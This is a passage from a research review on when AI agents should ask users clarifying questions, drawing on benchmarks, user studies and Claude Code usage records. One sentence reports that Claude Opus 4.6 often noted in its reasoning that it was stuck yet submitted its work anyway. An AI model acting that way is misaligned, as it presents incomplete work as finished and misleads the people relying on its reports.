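On MCP-Atlas, for example, full information about the goal at the start raised the success rate from 0.40 to 0.80, a gain of 0.40. Once the agent has done half the work on a guess about the goal, the answer can add at most 0.20 under the bound. Gulati and colleagues predicted that C would rise quickly when the goal was missing, because the goal affects nearly every later step, and more slowly when the agent didn't know which data to use, because only some steps need the data.

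The bound assumes that agents can't undo what they have done, which is true of a sent email but less so of a draft or a piece of code. Gulati and colleagues also make a slip in defining C(t) as a share of the actions taken so far. If the first action depended on the goal, C would reach 1 right after it, even with 19 actions to go. The bound makes more sense if C is a share of the whole task. They argue for the shape of C from how such work usually proceeds and do not measure it, so their results can agree with the bound but hardly test it.

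The table gives the proportion of cases in which the agent succeeded at least once in three attempts. Each case is one model on one task variant.

| Test and missing information | Cases | Never supplied | At 10% | At 30% | At 50% | At 70% | At 90% | Full instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas, goal | 18 | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.80 |
| MCP-Atlas, input | 28 | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.57 |
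| SWE-Bench Pro, goal | 21 | 0.46 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, constraint | 31 | 0.56 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.81 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, input | 24 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| TheAgentCompany, goal | 65 | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| TheAgentCompany, input | 50 | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.29 |

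The first row shows the steepest fall. In one of these tasks, the user asked for data in a format suitable for a spreadsheet, meaning CSV. Agents that learned this at 10% produced the right file. When they learned it at 50%, two of the three models had to throw away three to five actions, and at 90% all three had already finished in the wrong format. Missing inputs did less damage at first, because an agent that doesn't know which table holds the customer records can search the database to find out.

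Tasks on MCP-Atlas take between 6 and 20 actions, so the 10% message arrives after the first or second action, and the 30% message after the sixth at the latest. The fall from 0.78 to 0.50 is a difference of five cases out of 18. The result supports asking about the goal before starting work, but it can't show precisely how quickly the answer loses its value.

The paper's tables contradict its abstract, which says that supplying any kind of information after the midpoint leaves agents worse off than never supplying it. On SWE-Bench Pro, late information about goals, constraints and inputs was clearly better than none, even at the 90% point. Of the eleven combinations of test and information type, only goals and inputs on MCP-Atlas had lower success at both 70% and 90% than with no information. For goals, the difference was 0.01. The largest shortfall was for inputs at 90% (0.25 against 0.33),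 or about two cases out of 28.

In several other combinations, timing could make little difference. The office tasks were so hard that agents rarely succeeded even with full instructions, and they never succeeded when a constraint was missing. On MCP-Atlas, agents did as well without the constraint as with it (0.12 in both cases). In 12 SWE-Bench Pro cases with missing background knowledge, agents did better without the information than with it, which Gulati and colleagues attribute to chance.

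They also counted wasted work, meaning actions before the message that do not appear in a run with full instructions. On the office tasks, none of the actions before the message were wasted when it came at 10%, but 22% were when it came at 90%. On SWE-Bench Pro, wasted work rose from 0.7 actions to 10.4. It rose on all three tests, which makes it more consistent evidence that delay does harm. But this measure overstates the harm, because an agent that searches a database for the right table may learn something useful from the search.

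Different models tended to succeed on the same variants and under the same conditions, especially in the office tasks. Gulati and colleagues infer that the effects of timing come mostly from the tasks rather than the models. But the same pattern would appear if certain tasks were hard for every model, regardless of when the information arrived.

### When agents ask by themselves

In another 300 sessions on the office tasks, Gulati and colleagues let agents decide whether and when to ask. The agents' instructions did warn that the task might lack critical information and told them to ask for it. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. On average, GPT-5.2 asked its first question 43% of the way through and Claude halfway through.

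Gulati and colleagues conclude that no model asks at the best time. For questions about goals, this conclusion rests on the other two tests, because an early answer about the goal made no visible difference on the office tasks. Asking more often was not associated with more success. GPT-5.2, which asked more often than Claude, succeeded in 3% of its sessions and Claude in 11%, although the two models differ in many other ways.

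The asking rates also seem to depend heavily on the set-up. Pu and colleagues gave the same three models the same warning on tasks from the same simulated office, and the models asked in 87%, 79% and 32% of attempts. In 300 attempts on MCP-Atlas, Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked 266 questions when told that the user was waiting to answer, and 124 when told that the user was very busy. The extra 142 questions raised its average progress on the tasks by about nine percentage points.

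Pu and colleagues had another language model label faults in the agents' questions. One timing label marks a question that comes after the agent needed the answer. The other marks an agent that asks three or more questions, all in the first tenth of the task, without exploring first. The model labeled only 0 to 4% of attempts with questions as having errors of timing or strategy, and 21 to 31% as asking too little. Agents that asked anything averaged fewer than two questions, so most of them could not have received the second timing label. The low error rate therefore doesn't show that their timing was nearly always good.

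Newer models have since replaced all three, and *iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested some of them on 130 phone tasks, such as booking the user's usual restaurant for tomorrow. The agent can find the restaurant in a record of the user's past activity, but only the user knows the time and the number of guests. Claude Opus 5 did best, but it asked for only 44% of the details missing from the record and fully completed 48% of the tasks. Gemini 3.7 Flash asked for 11% of those details. In one case an agent booked a round trip for the dates the app had already filled in. Agents asked 2.3 times as many questions when the user's preferred option was unavailable, so they ask more readily when they meet an obstacle than when they have to notice for themselves that information is missing.

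Ning and colleagues then added a round of questions before the task began.

| | Share of needed details requested | Share of requests that were needed | Tasks fully completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5, asking when it chose | 26% | 60% | 39% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, with an opening round | 85% | 43% | 54% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, asking when it chose | 21% | 71% | 26% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, with an opening round | 69% | 61% | 35% |

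For Claude Sonnet 5, these percentages mean about 50 more useful answers per 100 tasks and more than 80 extra requests that the user didn't need. The opening round was clearly worthwhile if a wrong booking is much worse than an unnecessary question. The result is weaker evidence that early questions are better than late ones, because the opening round also included an instruction to look for gaps. Telling the agent to stop and look for gaps before each booking might have worked as well.

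### Gaps that appear only during the work

An opening round of questions works on these phone tasks because the agent can tell from the request and the record what it doesn't know. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) contains 300 programming and database tasks, each with three to five gaps in the information provided. The agent can find most of these gaps only after it has started. One database question asks for the number of "quick pit stops" without defining "quick", and another asks for an overall rating when the database has seven similar rating columns.

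Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of the gaps when it had full access to the databases and 11% when it saw only the task description. The drop was smallest for contradictory instructions, which an agent can often spot just by reading. But an agent that hasn't seen the seven columns has no reason to ask which one to use. The overall drop is the best evidence from these tests against asking everything first, and it doesn't depend on how well people answer.

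This finding is compatible with the steep losses on MCP-Atlas. Looking through a database commits an agent to very little, so it can look first and still ask before it builds. Gulati and colleagues counted time in actions, without separating looking from building, so their percentages do not measure how much an agent can safely explore before it asks.

Trinh and colleagues score questions with a measure called Ask-F1:

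Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Precision is the share of questions that concern a real gap in the information, and recall is the share of gaps that the agent asks about. An agent that finds four of five gaps by asking 50 questions has a recall of 80% but a precision of 8%, which gives a combined score of 14.5%. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 57.5% on the database tasks, higher than any other model tested. It solved 91% of them with full information and 39% when it had to find the gaps and ask about them. No model solved more than 10% of the programming tasks when it had to find and ask about the gaps. Claude often wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted its work anyway.

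Trinh and colleagues trained a smaller model with a reward of 0.3 for each question about information that was actually missing and a penalty of 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated question. After training, the model asked better questions and solved more tasks it had not seen before. Training on database tasks also helped with programming tasks, and vice versa.

### Users who reveal or change their preferences

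In these tests the user knows everything from the start and states it plainly when asked. The simulated travellers in *UserBench* only hint at what they want. One who wants a direct flight mentions a packed schedule and a wish to spend little time in transit, and the agent has to infer the preference. The program reveals a preference when the agent asks about the right subject, or when the conversation has gone several turns without progress. In the main test, the best of the mid-2025 models drew out 26% of the preferences by asking. The traveller's preferences never change, however, so the program would reveal the same one early or late in the conversation.

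*AcCoRD* comes closer to testing preferences that form at the moment of choice, such as the shopper's wish for carbon-fibre plates once the agent has mentioned them. In the shopping tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.80 out of 1 for satisfying ordinary unstated preferences and 0.23 for those triggered in this way. The gap was smaller in the travel tasks (0.88 against 0.65), perhaps because the agent had about 14 options for each booking, rather than more than a million products, and so was more likely to come across the right feature.

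The simulated shopper's instructions include the triggered wish from the start, along with a rule to deflect general questions about it, so early questions fail by design. A real shopper asked early about running shoes might well say "something springy for racing", which would lead a good agent to the carbon-fibre plates.

In other tests, the simulated users change their minds. In *When Users Change Their Minds*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026) turned tasks with checkable answers into conversations in which the user replaces or withdraws earlier requests. The average score fell from 0.476 to 0.384 as the amount of outdated information in the conversations increased. In *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026), simulated users added details, revised them and switched to different requests. Accuracy on school mathematics problems fell steadily as the number of changes grew.

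These users change their minds on schedule, so the tests can't show how often real people do. But they do show a problem that the formal models in the previous section left out, which is that an assistant that takes a provisional answer early and corrects it later may keep acting partly on the old one. Zhang and colleagues reduced this problem by having the agent write out the requirements still in force before it replied, which raised the average score on one set of tasks from 0.367 to 0.467. A travel assistant could keep a similar list and strike out the $110 limit once the traveller has accepted $140.

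### Answers that are always correct

The simulated human in HiL-Bench, a test by Gulati and colleagues, returns a stored true answer to any question about a real gap, no matter when the agent asks. The test includes only gaps with a single unambiguous resolution, which excludes anything a person would have to make up their mind about. In the early-or-late model, this makes early and late answers equally reliable, so only the loss from delay remains. Such results can show how much an assistant loses by waiting to ask, but not whether a traveller would answer better with the hotels on the screen.

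These results can still show how much better the later answer would have to be. Suppose that a wrong answer about the goal always makes the agent fail. On MCP-Atlas, an answer at 10% that is right with probability q then gives a success rate of 0.78q, and a perfectly reliable answer at 30% gives 0.50. Asking early is therefore better unless more than 36% of early answers are wrong. On SWE-Bench Pro, the corresponding figures are 0.86q and 0.81, so the early answer has to be right at least 94% of the time. Both thresholds would be lower if wrong answers did less harm. The samples are small, so these figures are only illustrations, but they suggest that a modest improvement in answers could justify waiting in some kinds of work and not in others.

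Making simulated users more realistic is difficult. Ning and colleagues checked their simulated user's replies by hand and found that 96.6% matched its hidden profile and answered exactly what the agent had asked. This makes the test fair to the agent, but Saracay and colleagues found with their sweater shoppers that few people are so well prepared. The simulated user that Pu and colleagues wrote for MCP-Atlas can say it isn't sure or can't remember when asked about details missing from the original instructions, but it can't say it is unsure what it wants.

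*Lost in Simulation* (2026) found that the same agent's results varied with the language model that played the user. The simulated users were also miscalibrated on tasks of different difficulty and showed demographic biases. The paper covers only one agent and one test, but there is no obvious reason why other tests would avoid these problems.

A designer could make a simulated traveller give worse answers three weeks before a trip than on the day. Any advantage the test then showed for asking later would be the one the designer had assumed, so the size of the difference has to come from studies of real people.

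## How people answer AI assistants in practice

A language model can interview someone before starting a task and ask about things they would not think to mention. *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023) reports an early test of this with GPT-4 and 388 people. The model had to predict which online articles each person would want to read, when they would think it acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, or which email addresses they thought a website should accept.

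### Interviews before a task

Some participants spent five minutes answering the model's questions, and others wrote a paragraph of instructions for it. The model either asked open questions, asked yes-or-no questions, or made up examples for people to judge, such as a particular email address. Everyone then judged a set of new cases. Li and colleagues scored the model by the probability it had given to each person's answer. For example, if it gave "yes" an 80% chance and the person said no, it scored 0.2.

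The interviews led to better predictions than the written instructions in 6 of 10 comparisons, and in 7 of 10 when the score also rewarded speed. Yes-or-no questions did better on all three subjects, though the bread experiment was too small to be conclusive. People generally found the interviews no more mentally demanding than writing instructions, and often less so.

The results for email addresses are the most relevant to timing. The model's predictions were slightly worse with a person's written instructions than with no information about that person, although this could be chance. One participant wrote that addresses should end in .com or .co.uk, then accepted one ending in .edu a few minutes later. Only asking about made-up addresses gave clearly better predictions than having no information. Those questions came just as early as the general ones, so people's answers could become more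 useful without being collected later. The test favours examples somewhat, because people's final judgements were also about individual addresses.

Li and colleagues also checked whether the interviews had changed people's views. About the same proportion of people said yes to each test case whether they had talked to the model or written instructions. There was therefore no sign that the model pushed people in one direction, although changes in opposite directions would cancel out in this comparison.

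A later method for training such interviewers, *TO-GATE* (2025), relies on conversations generated with GPT-4, and the paper acknowledges that real people may differ from the simulated ones.

### Less checking after a question

Answering an assistant's questions can change how people treat its later responses. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had 180 people use an assistant for everyday decisions such as buying earbuds or planning a night in New York. Half first answered two questions about their preferences, each with two options and the drawbacks of both. Everyone saw three prepared responses, two of which broke a requirement stated in the brief beside the chat. In one scenario, a new door lock had to be in place within a week. If someone said they would rather fit it themselves, a faulty response recommended a lock that suited this preference but would take two weeks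 to arrive.

| | Not asked | Asked two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Average time reading a response | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Correct responses accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty responses accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Faulty responses where people pointed out the fault | 38% | 30% |

People who had answered questions had good reason to accept more of the correct responses, because those responses followed their stated preferences, while the other group got options picked at random. This difference may also explain part of the rise in accepted mistakes, since someone who likes a plan has less reason to ask for changes. The fall in the last row was not statistically significant.

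A comparison within the group that answered questions is more convincing. People accepted 60% of the responses when the mistake was in a part of the plan that a question had covered, and 43% when it was in the part that no question had covered. They also pointed out the mistake less often when a question had covered that part (23% against 37%). Both kinds of response contained one part chosen without asking, so a better match to people's tastes doesn't easily explain the gap. People may have assumed that an assistant that had asked about the installation had got everything about it right.

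This is a problem for taking a provisional answer early and confirming it later, because the first question may make people less likely to reconsider. A traveller who has said they want to stay by the river may see a riverside hotel, feel understood, and overlook that it costs more than their limit. The assistant could reduce this risk by showing the limit next to the price when it asks for confirmation. Zheng and colleagues did not test whether asking later would have the same effect.

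### Corrections to plans and to work in progress

Some assistants show people a plan before carrying it out, which lets them correct several decisions in one sitting. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) compared correcting the plan with correcting the agent as it works. The study gave 248 people six tasks, such as exchanging currency, setting alarms and arranging a trip to Japan. An agent based on GPT-3.5 wrote a plan for each task and carried it out in a simulated environment. One group let the agent do everything. Of the other groups, one could edit the plan, one could correct each action before the agent took it, and one could do both.

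The table shows the average proportion of tasks that ended correctly, and the figures for three of the tasks.

| | No involvement | Could correct actions | Could edit the plan | Could do both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six tasks | 54% | 53% | 47% | 56% |
| Currency exchange (flawed plan) | 0% | 0% | 10% | 13% |
| Alarms (correct plan) | 95% | 89% | 75% | 82% |
| Trip to Japan (correct plan) | 6% | 23% | 3% | 22% |

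The plan for the currency exchange put two transactions into one step, and the agent carried out only one of them. Editing the plan was the only way to fix this, but few people managed it. The plan for the alarms was already correct, and people's edits made it worse. The plan for the Japan trip was also correct, but the agent often chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. People who could step in at that point did better because they could compare the itinerary with the request.

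He et al. conclude that involving people during the work brings more consistent benefits than involving them in planning. The evidence is thin, since the averages hardly differ and only the task about a trip to Japan showed a clear gain from correcting actions. Getting involved also took more mental effort and left people less confident.

People were poor at noticing which plans needed their help. Among those who could not edit the plans, at least 90% trusted a flawed plan for booking a television repair. Current agents make fewer mistakes than GPT-3.5 did, but a plan with one mistake may be harder to check than a plan with several.

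The researchers had also decided in advance what counted as a correct result, so the experiment tested whether people could spot errors in someone else's instructions. A person could be bad at this and still know exactly which hotel they want.

*Cocoa* (2024) tested a document editor of the same name, in which an agent proposes a list of steps for a research question. The user can edit the steps, take some over, and correct each result before the agent continues. Sixteen researchers used it on questions from their own projects, and also used an ordinary chat window with the same agent. They found Cocoa easier to steer, with a median rating of 4 out of 5 compared with 3 for the chat, but no more useful.

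The researchers taking part edited 28 of the 86 steps. Several changed the plan after seeing what an earlier step had produced. One looked at the papers the agent had found, then ran the search again to cover the journals and conferences they preferred. Seven went on to use Cocoa for a week, and they also revised their plans as the results changed how they understood the problem. This is what one would expect if people work out what they want by seeing results. But the study did not score the revised plans against the original ones, and the equal ratings for usefulness give reason to doubt that the revisions made a large difference.

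*Magentic-UI* (2025) describes a Microsoft prototype that browses the web and lets people change its plan at any time. In an hour-long study with 12 people, seven edited a plan before the agent started, usually to add their own preferences. Ten made changes while it was working, with mixed success. One complained that the agent seemed to stick to its original idea when they added an option. In the tests with simulated users, agents also kept acting on outdated requests.

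Five of the 12 participants wanted the agent to ask more questions when a task was vague. One suggested that it ask about the user's budget and whether they were vegan before recommending restaurants, which an assistant can easily do at the start. Two preferred to answer several questions in one interruption rather than be interrupted repeatedly. Participants also disliked needless confirmations. Six saw no need to approve putting an item in a shopping basket, and three were annoyed at having to approve changes they had asked for.

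*Elicitive User Interfaces* (2026) found that reactions to being asked varied more between people than between tasks. People also began to form preferences about how they wanted to be asked as they gained experience. If this is typical, an assistant that asks new users when they would like to be questioned may also get an answer constructed on the spot, and should check it after a few tasks. The follow-up study lasted three days and had only three participants, so it can't show how stable these preferences are.

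*Compass vs Railway Tracks* (2026) proposes that an assistant produce a rough draft before doing the whole job, so that people can discover what they want by reacting to it. The assistant would choose the kind of draft according to what it was unsure about, and add comments where it most needed their opinion. For the trip to Savannah, the draft might be a one-page itinerary with typical prices, made before the assistant has searched thoroughly. The travellers would then have something concrete to react to while everything was still easy to change.

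### When current assistants ask

Some commercial assistants ask their questions at the start. As an example, Zheng and colleagues cite OpenAI's documentation for deep research, a tool that searches at length before it writes a report.

Coding agents often agree on a plan with the user before starting work. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a Plan Mode for this. It can also pause during a task to ask a question, and by default it asks the user to approve each action.

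Magentic-UI consults the user both before and during a task. It first drafts a plan that the user can edit, rewrite or accept, and it may search the web while drafting. Once it starts work, it is instructed to do its best before asking for help. A separate check looks for actions that it can't undo. For this check, the developers label each type of action as always irreversible (such as uploading a file), never irreversible (such as scrolling) or possibly irreversible (such as clicking a button). A language model assesses each click, and the agent asks the user for approval if the model determines that it is needed.

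In terms of the early-or-late model, this last rule depends on how hard a mistake would be to correct, not on whether the person can give a better answer at that moment. A traveller asked to approve a non-refundable hotel can still stop the payment, but the assistant may already have discarded the hotels they would have preferred.

### Records of everyday use

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) describes when Claude Code asks questions while it works. It draws on samples of 500,000 completed turns and 500,000 interruptions, where a turn is the stretch of work between a user's message and the next stop. A language model sorted the stops and interruptions by cause. The table shows the five most common reasons for each.

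| Why Claude Code stopped | Share | Why people interrupted it | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or a correction | 32% |
| To gather test results or diagnostic information | 21% | It was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To ask for passwords or other access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
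| To get approval for an action | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Agents most often stop to let the user choose between two or more ways to proceed. These stops look most like questions asked at the moment of choice. Far fewer stops are due to vague requests. An agent could have asked about some of those requests before starting, though it may discover that a request is incomplete only after reading the code.

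Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic takes this as a sign that the agent has some sense of its own uncertainty, but warns that it may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions.

People also supervise the agent differently as they gain experience. New users let it act without approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for users with 750 sessions. The share of turns that users interrupt also rises, from 5% to about 9%. Experienced users seem to prefer watching the agent work and interrupting it over approving each action beforehand. However, people who disliked working this way may have stopped using the tool, and experienced users may take on harder tasks, both of which could contribute to these differences.

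*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) found that Claude Code asked for clarification much less often than in Anthropic's data. In almost 18,000 sessions that open-source developers agreed to share, it asked in about 3% of turns, and users interrupted it in 3.5 to 5.2%. In Anthropic's data, the agent asked more often than people interrupted. Cosmic, a software company, puts the rates for the most complex tasks in Anthropic's study at 16.4% for questions and 7.1% for interruptions. The two studies cover different users and may count questions differently, so neither gives a general rate.

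Developers in the SWE-chat data also objected to the agent's work after about 46% of their prompts, by correcting it, rejecting it or reporting a failure. Baumann and colleagues suggest that agents are gaining independence faster than they are learning when to seek guidance. That may be right, but many of these objections concern code that doesn't work, and asking developers about their preferences wouldn't have prevented those. In other cases, it may have been quicker to let the agent try something and then correct it than to answer a question.

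Unlike the tests with simulated users, these records give a rough idea of how often real people change their minds. A language model labelled the developer as changing goals partway through in 4.6% of the sessions where the agent wrote nearly all the code, and in 8.0% of the others. The most common type of user kept the same goal and corrected the details. In Anthropic's study, 5% of interruptions changed the requirements. Together, these results suggest that asking about the overall goal early is fairly safe in programming. Early answers about details are harder to judge, because the records don't show whether the developer knew a detail all along or decided on it after seeing the code.

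### Records without a measure of answer quality

A record can show that an agent asked a question 20 minutes into a task and that the developer chose the second option, but not whether that option was better for them. If the code survives, the developer may have kept it because it was what they wanted or because they never looked at it closely. Baumann and colleagues found that developers kept 65% of the agent's code when it wrote nearly everything, compared with 56% when they shared the work, and note that the higher figure may reflect less scrutiny.

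Comparing early and late questions in these records would also be misleading. Agents probably ask about different things at the start of a task than in the middle, and the later questions may be harder. That alone could lead developers to reverse more of their later answers.

A larger collection of records would have the same faults. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) draws on 20,574 sessions, some of them from SWE-chat, and a later study by Anthropic covers about 400,000. To learn whether timing affects answer quality, researchers would have to decide at random when the agent asks, then find out separately what each person wanted.

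No published study appears to have asked real users of a language-model assistant the same preference question early and late and scored both sets of answers. Gulati and colleagues report that none of the earlier work they reviewed on clarifying questions varied when the questions were asked. Elbitar and colleagues did vary the timing with real people in an experiment on phone permissions, but they did not measure whether people answered well.

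Researchers have already used most of the methods such a study would need. He and colleagues showed how to involve different groups at different stages of the same task, and Li and colleagues showed how to score a model against people's own judgements instead of a prepared solution. The study would also need to record how carefully people check the final result. Otherwise, if early questions make people less critical, as Zheng and colleagues found, the early answers could look better than they were because people accepted the result more readily.
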